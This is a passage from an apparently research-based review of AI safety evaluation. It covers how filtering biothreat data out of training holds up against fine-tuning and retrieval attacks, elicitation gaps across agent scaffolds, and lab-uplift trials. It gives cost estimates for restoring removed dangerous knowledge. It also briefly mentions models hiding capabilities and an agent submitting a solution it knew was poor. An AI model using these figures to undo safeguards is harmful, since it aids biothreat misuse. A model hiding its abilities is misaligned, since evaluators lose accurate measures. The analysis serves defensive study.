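Filtering does much better. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. They chose to remove too much rather than too little. Even with a second filter that judged the flagged documents more carefully, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

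Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the standard test, so the researchers first had to fix it. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version, in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare them. On this version, the filtered models did about as badly as random guessing. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no overall decline.

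O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up.

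Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology soon restored the circuit-broken models' knowledge of biological threats. It didn't change the filtered models' scores, because those models had no such knowledge to restore.

But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens the models were trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tune would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had the text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their models' resistance is modest in absolute terms. They point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more for little extra money.

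O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection by teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite a collection of biology papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

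### The open-book test

A filtered model may not need fine-tuning if somebody gives it the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, while a non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers tested the models twice, once "closed-book" and once with the abstract in the input.

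The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read, so retrieval could supply the missing facts without any change to the model. The circuit-broken models still answered badly when given the abstract, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from. Combining the two defences therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combined ones.

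The test made retrieval easy by giving each model the right passage. A person who had to find the passage first could often just read it, so the result matters more for projects that need many facts or for agents that do their own searching.

### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Maiwald and colleagues asked whether filtering protects larger models better than smaller ones. They studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins as a chatbot learns from sequences of words. Developers usually release these models with open weights. The models are far smaller than leading chatbots, so the researchers could train them from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

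The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. Each filtered model was compared with an unfiltered one of the same size on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch.

Filtering did more damage to viral tasks in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. The mutation score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model gained 0.196 on viral proteins, while a model trained without any viral proteins gained only 0.071. On other proteins, they gained almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. One virus family accounted for most of the loss, and some families showed almost none.

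After fine-tuning on the removed proteins, the filtered models matched the unfiltered ones at every size. The table shows the cost. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar range for filling in sequences at the largest size, and the other figures are their computing estimates converted to dollars at the same rate.

| Parameters | Filling in sequences | Predicting mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
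| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The ranges are wide because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. Even the longest repair took at most about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 315 billion used in the original training. It also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would hardly matter to someone who wanted only the viral skill.

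### Whether size could make filtering durable

Maiwald and colleagues think filtering might plausibly become a serious obstacle in much larger models if the computing needed for recovery keeps rising. Based on their figures, those models would seem to have to be enormous. Recovering the sequence task took three to six times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. But each token takes about four times as much computing in the larger model, so most of the increase, and possibly all of it, came from training a bigger model rather than from needing more data.

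If the cost of repair rises in proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost $4,700 to $7,900 to repair. The cost would reach $1 million at roughly 40 to 60 trillion parameters, and that threshold would rise as computing gets cheaper. This is a crude extrapolation from one type of model, with one training run at each size. The effect of filtering was also still growing when training stopped, so models trained for longer might cost more to repair.

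The evidence from language models is mixed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Like Maiwald and colleagues, they found that filtering did more damage in larger models. At the largest size, removing medical documents left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual medical words and phrases, even in documents about other subjects, reduced it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

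On recovery, however, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up, whereas larger protein models needed a larger share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model on the same amount. The quality of the filter also mattered. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, but undoing the finer filter took 13 times as many. The tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* therefore seems less likely to apply to filtering in general.

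Developers can also actively suppress the knowledge they leave out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models on data without medical documents, but at regular intervals added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. At about 1 billion parameters, a model protected only by filtering needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered one on medical text. With suppression as well, the model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, suppression raised the number only threefold.

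That trend is more encouraging, but it starts from a tiny amount of training. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of the model's original training, and processing them would cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used. Catching up is also easier on medical text than on medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 0.08% of the original training, the suppressed model still did worse on the questions than the model protected only by filtering. A developer who relied on one measure could therefore badly misjudge the safety margin.

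### Evo 2

Biologists already use models trained on filtered data. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this worked in the 7-billion-parameter version.

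The researchers first fine-tuned the model on some viruses and tested it on unseen relatives. When the unseen virus was another species in the same genus, the model learned to predict its sequence as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training, in less than an hour on an H100. When the researchers held out a whole genus, the model improved much less, and in one of their two cases it showed no significant improvement after 2,000 steps. Somebody trying to restore the missing knowledge therefore wouldn't need data from every species, but would need it from reasonably close relatives. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that removing some viral families had little effect on a model's performance on the rest. Both results suggest that controlling access to data could help if the controls cover whole groups of related viruses.

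Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 hours of H100 time, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour. The new score was close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

Fine-tuning may not have been necessary. The researchers fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal signals, using a small set of measured mutations as examples, and it reached 0.159 on a similar test without any change to the model. They conclude that some of the relevant knowledge was already there, despite the filtering. But some of the score came from the examples, because the same method reached about 0.10 with a language model that had never trained on genetic sequences. There is also no unfiltered version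 of Evo 2 to compare against, so nobody knows how much the filter removed. This test is less controlled than the protein study, but it shows that deleting a subject from the data doesn't guarantee that premise 2 is true.

### Data, expertise and real harm

All these prices leave out the cost of the data. The researchers already had suitable text or sequences, either because they had just removed them or because collections existed. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave this cost out, since most of the relevant sequences are public. For language models, the data may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark they used and its training documents cost over $200,000 to make, even though they cover fairly harmless material. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble and would need people who could recognise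 it. O'Brien and colleagues don't know how good such a collection would have to be for the fine-tune to work.

Some attackers also lack the skill to fine-tune a model. This obstacle is probably shrinking, since coding agents can now do much of the work, but a novice would still struggle to tell whether the result was any good.

The scores provide little evidence about harm. A correlation of 0.164 is weak, and Wei and colleagues say their findings don't show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, and a person who knows the facts may still lack the materials or practical skill to use them. If so, under the product rule, restoring the facts would achieve little.

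The low prices therefore show that a model's ignorance of a subject is a weak barrier on its own when the data are easy to get, but not that a harmful project becomes feasible for $79. Likewise, the developer can't treat a model's low score after filtering as evidence that the project is out of reach.

### When the developer controls the missing knowledge

The ease of restoring knowledge can be an advantage if only the developer can do it. Outsiders can't normally change a closed model's parameters, so the developer could leave a dangerous subject out of the model, then supply it to selected users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version of the model that can search a restricted database. A vaccine laboratory might get answers about virology that the public version couldn't give.

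The protection would then depend on who can get the text. If the public version can search the web, it can read anything published there, and a user who has the missing document can paste it into the conversation. A developer would still need to monitor what users ask and what the model retrieves. But a user who got past the filtered model's refusals would get less from it than from a model that had learned the subject, so filtering would still be a real improvement over relying on refusals.

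Roland and colleagues added small modules to a language model and directed most of what it learned from each sensitive subject into that subject's module. The developer can then switch a module off for users who don't need it. In a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for subjects including virology and cybersecurity, this worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each group of users, and it took one training run instead of five. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, so four modules give 16 versions of the model.

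The modules also worked better than filtering when the data was badly labelled. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, ordinary filtering let through much of the sensitive material, and the filtered model learned the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model would have after 85% of its training. The model with its modules switched off knew them only as well as an unfiltered model would have after 60%. Roland and colleagues haven't tested the method at the scale of leading models, and they warn that some dangerous skills may overlap too much with useful ones to separate. A developer could delete the modules before releasing a model with open weights. Anyone with the right data could then try to reteach the model the missing subjects, and Roland and colleagues expect a large enough effort to succeed at least partly.

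## How far repairs raise a model above its tested level

Researchers who filter a model's training data can train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data, and its score shows how good the filtered model could become if repaired. Ordinary models have no such comparison, so a tester who sees a low score can't tell how much higher it would have been with better instructions, more tools or a longer run. The difference between a model's tested score and the score it could reach is the elicitation gap. A clear failure is fairly good evidence that a skill is missing if the gap is usually a few points, but much weaker evidence if the gap is often 30 points.

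### Why a score is a lower bound

Researchers usually estimate the gap by running one model in two set-ups and subtracting one score from the other. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. With this scaffold, the model fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%, so the measured gap was about 29 points. The best scaffolds typically use more computing on each task, and many have prompts written for that benchmark. The true gap is presumably larger, because somebody could write a better scaffold.

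A failed attempt usually reveals less about a model's ability than a success, because the model may only have run out of time or money. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limited each attempt at its security tasks to 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that each of the six longest tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth every time too when AISI removed the limit. AISI knows that the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it so that it can compare models over time.

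In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as testers normally do. They also summarised old material when the input got too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, command-line work and expert knowledge, but much less on some other tests. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate each generation's ability by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of score against tokens. Such a curve is also more useful than a single score for estimating a safety margin, because it shows roughly how many tokens each level of performance requires.

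Some scores overstate how well a model would do outside the test. In one version of the experiment, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a test of software engineering, but many real projects don't provide it. A model may also have seen the answers in training, or have been trained in the same scaffold the testers use. *DCAS* (2026) found that every fine-tuned coding agent it studied did worse in at least one scaffold other than the one it was trained in. A score is therefore a lower bound on what a skilled person could get from the model on similar tasks, but the model may do worse in another scaffold or outside the test.

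Published failures can also mislead because the models in academic papers are often old. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. But they had to estimate most of the testing dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points, so 10.45 points may be too high.

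Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, yet about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper reporting that AI can't do C may therefore describe a cheap model from two years earlier with no tools, and a weakest-link argument that cites it would contain the same mistake.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a quiz are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more training compute that would have given the same improvement as the repair. The calculation has four steps:

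1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the repair and measure the new, higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of compute needed to train an unrepaired model that reaches the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is a repair to a rater for proposed solutions to mathematics problems. The original rater had learned only from whether final answers were right. OpenAI's researchers trained a new one on people's judgements of every step in the reasoning, and the share of problems solved rose from about 52% to 60%. A model with about 200 times as much training compute had reached 72% with the old kind of rater. Multiplying the compute by 200 was therefore worth 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8 points from the new rater are worth

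200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much training compute. The extra training used about 0.001% of the compute that had gone into the original model. The labour cost far more, because people had to judge 800,000 steps. Even at five seconds each, that is over 1,000 hours of work.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed 14 repairs in this way, using other researchers' results. The table shows some of them. A "greater than" sign means the repaired model beat the larger model it was compared with, so the gain could be higher than the figure shown.

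| Repair | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser for answering questions | > 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Rater that picks from 100 solutions | > 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Rater trained on each reasoning step | about 8 | 0.001% | unchanged from the older rater |
| Agent scaffold for programming | > 10 | none | 80 times higher |
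| Fine-tune on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues say in their summary that some repairs improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, for less than 1% of the training cost. The higher running costs matter to a company with millions of users but much less to someone who wants one hard problem solved, because 80 cheap calls cost almost nothing compared with the roughly $50 million of computing used to train GPT-4.

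These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models released between 2020 and 2023, which had little training as agents, and developers have since built several of the repairs into their products. The figures were also rough at the time. Some of the larger models had too little training data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the repairs look better. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it with newer data. They also suspected that repairs have diminishing returns, in which case a gain of 10 and a gain of 8 would combine to less than 80.

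A large gain may also mean only that extra training is a poor way to improve that skill. Under the same assumption about doublings, fine-tuning on scientific papers and then voting on the answers was estimated to be worth 1.2 million times the compute on one mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible. If a bare model could never do the task at any size, the gain has no meaningful value. This seriously limits the unit's use in weakest-link arguments, which are about skills that a model may lack completely. The unit is good for comparing repairs that improve an existing skill, but the safety margin still has to be measured by what the repair costs.

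A gain on one skill is also weak evidence of gains on others. Toolformer's gains in mathematics, for example, did not extend to translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

### GPT-4 before and after training as an agent

In 2024, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment to find out how much capability a test might miss. It used 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one and answering questions using a browser. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off.

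Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version completed 30% in the same scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced about as large an improvement.

To improve the agent further, METR rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a rater, trained on 8,947 human judgements, to choose one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of six percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

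METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because its staff couldn't change the model's parameters directly and tried only some of the available techniques. The tasks also weren't chosen to test dangerous abilities, which may be further from what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to do and so easier to improve. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4, so the jump from 5% to 30% may overstate the gain.

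The same model performed noticeably worse with two popular public scaffolds than with METR's simple one. A tester who had picked either of them would have unknowingly had a larger gap between the model's tested level and the level it could reach with repairs.

### Three scaffolds and five models

By 2026, developers had trained their models much more heavily as agents, so METR's result suggests that scaffolds should matter less. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this and predicted in advance that the gap would be smaller in stronger models. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 53 questions at its easiest level and the 86 at the next level, and gave each model three attempts at every question in each of three scaffolds:

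- a simple loop with no separate planning stage
- a team of three roles, in which a planner sets out the steps, an actor carries them out and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough
- a plan written in advance, which the model then carries out in a fresh session

The table gives the results on the harder questions, calculated from Starace's counts. A software fault ended many of the Anthropic models' runs in the two structured scaffolds. The percentages exclude those runs, and the last column shows the gap if those runs are counted as wrong.

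| Model | Simple loop | Three roles | Plan in advance | Gap | Gap with faulty runs as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

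Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap, at 28 points. On the easier questions, the gap did shrink as predicted in the stronger Anthropic models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace concluded that the elicitation gap does not necessarily shrink as models improve.

That is true, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 28 points suggest. The simple loop had a web browser instead of the structured scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor, so comparing it with them mixes the effect of a scaffold's structure with the effect of its tools. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and their scores differed by only one point for Opus and three for Sonnet, but by 26 for Haiku, the weakest model. Much of Opus's gain may therefore have come from the search tool.

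Whether the missing piece was a search tool or a planner hardly affects a weakest-link argument, since both are easy to add, but it does matter for predicting what will happen with the next model. The comparison with identical tools somewhat supports the idea that strong models depend less on how a scaffold organises their work, although Gemini still gained 11 points from planning in advance.

Starace had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save money. A separate planning stage may have replaced some of the thinking the models would normally do themselves. If so, the gaps would be smaller in ordinary use. The answers are public, so memorization may have raised some of the scores. And if the software fault occurred more often on harder questions, leaving those runs out would inflate the structured scaffolds' scores.

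### The same accuracy for a hundredth of the price

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They used results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. The leaderboard typically runs each model in a general scaffold and in another made for the benchmark.

Most of the specialised scaffolds improved accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to about two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance has been falling roughly tenfold a year. Such a drop could greatly reduce a safety margin even if the model's best score stayed the same. For example, a project that needs 1,000 attempts would cost $50,000 at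 $50 each, but $500 at 50 cents each.

The effects varied a lot between models. On a scientific programming benchmark, a scaffold that has the model debug its own work made every model cheaper to run and more accurate, but on GAIA, switching to a scaffold designed for online research helped some models and harmed others. A model that beat another in the first GAIA scaffold had only about a 58% chance of beating it in the second. A repair that fails on one model may therefore work on another of similar strength.

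All of these gains are relative to the leaderboard's general scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action. Gundlach and colleagues note that many scaffolds would show far larger gains over a baseline with no tools. They also couldn't tell which parts of a scaffold produced the improvement, and some specialised scaffolds may work only on the benchmarks they were built for.

### Where commercial scaffolds added nothing

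METR reached a different result in February 2026. It tested Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, because critics had suggested that METR's simpler scaffolds were holding models back. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model can complete it at a stated success rate.

METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop. It measured GPT-5's in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them. To allow for chance, METR repeatedly drew new samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its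 result.

Some of the failures came from a mismatch between the scaffold and the test. Codex and Claude Code are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, and nobody did so in METR's tests. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to accept it. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR also thought that small changes to how it ran the two products might improve their results moderately.

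### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different changes from different starting points. A scaffold can be much better than an awkward alternative but no better than a good simple one. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, where the alternatives were the general Python scaffold and one made for the benchmark. METR compared Claude Code with a simple loop that already worked well for programming.

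How much a repair adds also depends on the model's training. GPT-4 gained 25 points when OpenAI trained it to act as an agent, and perhaps eight from METR's work afterwards. By 2026, developers were training models extensively on programming, the main subject of METR's tests. A scaffold that reminds a model to plan adds little if the model already plans. Starace's models had to answer research questions with their reasoning switched off, so a scaffold had more to add. Training a model in one scaffold can also make it worse in others, as *DCAS* found, so part of a measured gap between scaffolds may be a loss in the worse one rather than a gain in the better one.

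The largest gains came from scaffolds aimed at a specific weakness. Incalmo supplied the detailed commands that models kept getting wrong, whereas Claude Code and Codex are general products. The scaffolds that Qian and colleagues tested also targeted one kind of reasoning, and different scaffolds fixed different mistakes. Together, the top scaffolds corrected 97% of the model's original wrong answers, more than any single scaffold did. This suggests that scores could rise above the best so far, although nobody has built a system that always picks the right scaffold.

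A repair is therefore likely to help most when it supplies something specific that the model's training and existing tools don't. This counts against weakest-link arguments, because the missing skill is often one that developers had no reason to train. METR's results are fairly reassuring about general programming ability, where developers have already done much of the elicitation, but they are weaker evidence about a neglected skill that someone tries to repair.

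### Gains after release

Researchers have tried, with limited success, to forecast how much a model improves between its release and the day people stop using it. In a preliminary write-up for SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Eli and Joel extended Davidson and colleagues' analysis to estimate how quickly repairs improve. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how repairs combine, and on benchmarks closer to dangerous abilities.

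In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best models would fix 54% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available elicitation. For Cybench, a set of security challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put less effort into improving scores there, so a small gap may just reflect a lack of effort.

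Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple scaffolds was too low. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, fixed 75.2% of the bugs when run in Lin and colleagues' bare starting scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for models using more computing power as they work. The new models closed much of the expected gap without elaborate scaffolds.

Few researchers have followed a fixed model over time. The closest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score on software engineering nearly doubled when other developers' scaffolds replaced a simple one. But the two scores came from different set-ups, and nobody repeated one test at regular intervals. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built, also on software engineering. The best agents' advantage peaked in late 2024,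 when their average success rate was almost 40% higher. Until then, even the newest model in a simple scaffold had failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap then began to narrow. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy or developers hadn't yet written good scaffolds for the latest models.

A model can also improve because its developer keeps training it under the same name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of the institute's simulated networks. The parameters had presumably changed between versions, so this isn't an example of a fixed model improving. But a customer or regulator who relied on the first test would still have underestimated the later version.

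Improvements that come only from scaffolds are easier to miss. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that leading developers already test with strong scaffolds but mostly reassess a model after a training event, so a new scaffold may not prompt another test. The paper proposes an experiment that holds the model fixed and adds one ability at a time. The agent would start with no tools, then gain the ability to run tests, then to search for code, and finally to write and keep its own tools. The results could show whether each addition lets the agent do new tasks or just finish the same ones sooner.

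### Untapped capability

Researchers disagree about how much ability remains hidden in today's models. Those who think a lot does point out that people were still finding new uses for GPT-3 long after its release, and that developers now replace models so quickly that nobody explores any one of them thoroughly. They argue that sceptics' inability to name a hidden skill doesn't show that none exist, because nobody could have listed GPT-3's hidden abilities at its release either.

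The opposing view is that developers have already made most of the easy gains. Reinforcement learning now rewards models for succeeding at long tasks, which teaches them many of the habits that early scaffolds had to impose. The remaining gains often require a person's time and knowledge for each new task, and some of the resulting success is due to that person. Waiting six months for a better model may then achieve more than spending that time on a scaffold. METR's two studies support this for programming.

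The evidence from larger budgets favours the first view. McFadyen and colleagues found that several models' scores were still rising when the experiment ended, and AISI thinks recent models would probably do better with more than the 100 million tokens it allows on its simulated networks. Whether this counts as untapped capability depends on who is paying. An improvement that costs thousands of dollars per task is no use to most businesses, but somebody with one harmful project could easily afford it.

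A direct test would take the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago, give them the best current scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, and see how close they come to today's models. Existing evidence suggests that how close they come depends on the task. In AISI's data, older models with better scaffolds kept up with newer ones in software engineering for a time. In the theory-of-mind tests, GPT-5.4-mini with a good scaffold easily beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 without one.

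If the next model outperforms the scaffolded version of the current one, a weakest-link argument still won't hold for long, because the new model has the missing skill without repairs. But once attackers can use the new model, repairing the old one adds little danger. Hidden ability therefore matters most in the strongest model available, because nobody yet has a better one to compare it with.

Looking at the skills a developer has trained hardest can limit the uncertainty about how far repairs would raise a model. If the model programs very well but runs a simulated shop badly, a cautious tester could assume that better elicitation would make it about as good at running the shop. This gives a rough upper limit on the improvement before any repairs are made. The limit is probably too high for some skills, because programming gives quicker and clearer feedback than tasks like shopkeeping.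 It could also be too low if the model is hiding what it can do, or if today's elicitation methods work less well on more capable models.

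## Weaknesses that cheap repairs have not fixed

Nearly all the repairs described so far were for tasks done on a computer, where a program could usually score the result. This is the best defence of the weakest-link argument. Repairs work well when attempts take little effort and are easy to judge, so if a project needs a different kind of skill, a model's weakness in it may be much harder to repair than these experiments suggest.

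Published results probably also overstate how well repairs work, because researchers are more likely to write up a scaffold that worked than one that did nothing. Some serious attempts failed even on computer-based tasks, including OpenAI's fine-tune for cybersecurity and METR's test of commercial scaffolds. Skill C also may not be missing forever. A company deciding whether to release a model needs premise 3 to hold for the people who might misuse it, for as long as the model is in use.

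Anyone making this case has to name a skill that is still weak after attempts to repair it. The best candidates are hands-on laboratory work and judgement in open-ended research. Staying coherent over long projects was a good candidate until recently.

### Novices in the laboratory

Chatbots can explain laboratory procedures but can't physically carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of how much these explanations help. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet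 and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

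The results on the other measures were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

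AI makes a much clearer difference when the biology is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The pattern seems similar for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

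### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people get only from practice, explained only part of the trial's result. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, joining pieces of DNA. Before starting any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces and method, and a computer can work out both.

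The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

Of the 60 people, 29 (48%) got the choice right and 12 of those (41%) succeeded at the bench, so by the product rule the overall success rate was 20%. If better advice had led everyone to the right choice and the success rate at the bench had stayed at 41%, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better, so part of the weakness has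 already gone. The rest may be harder to remove, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed.

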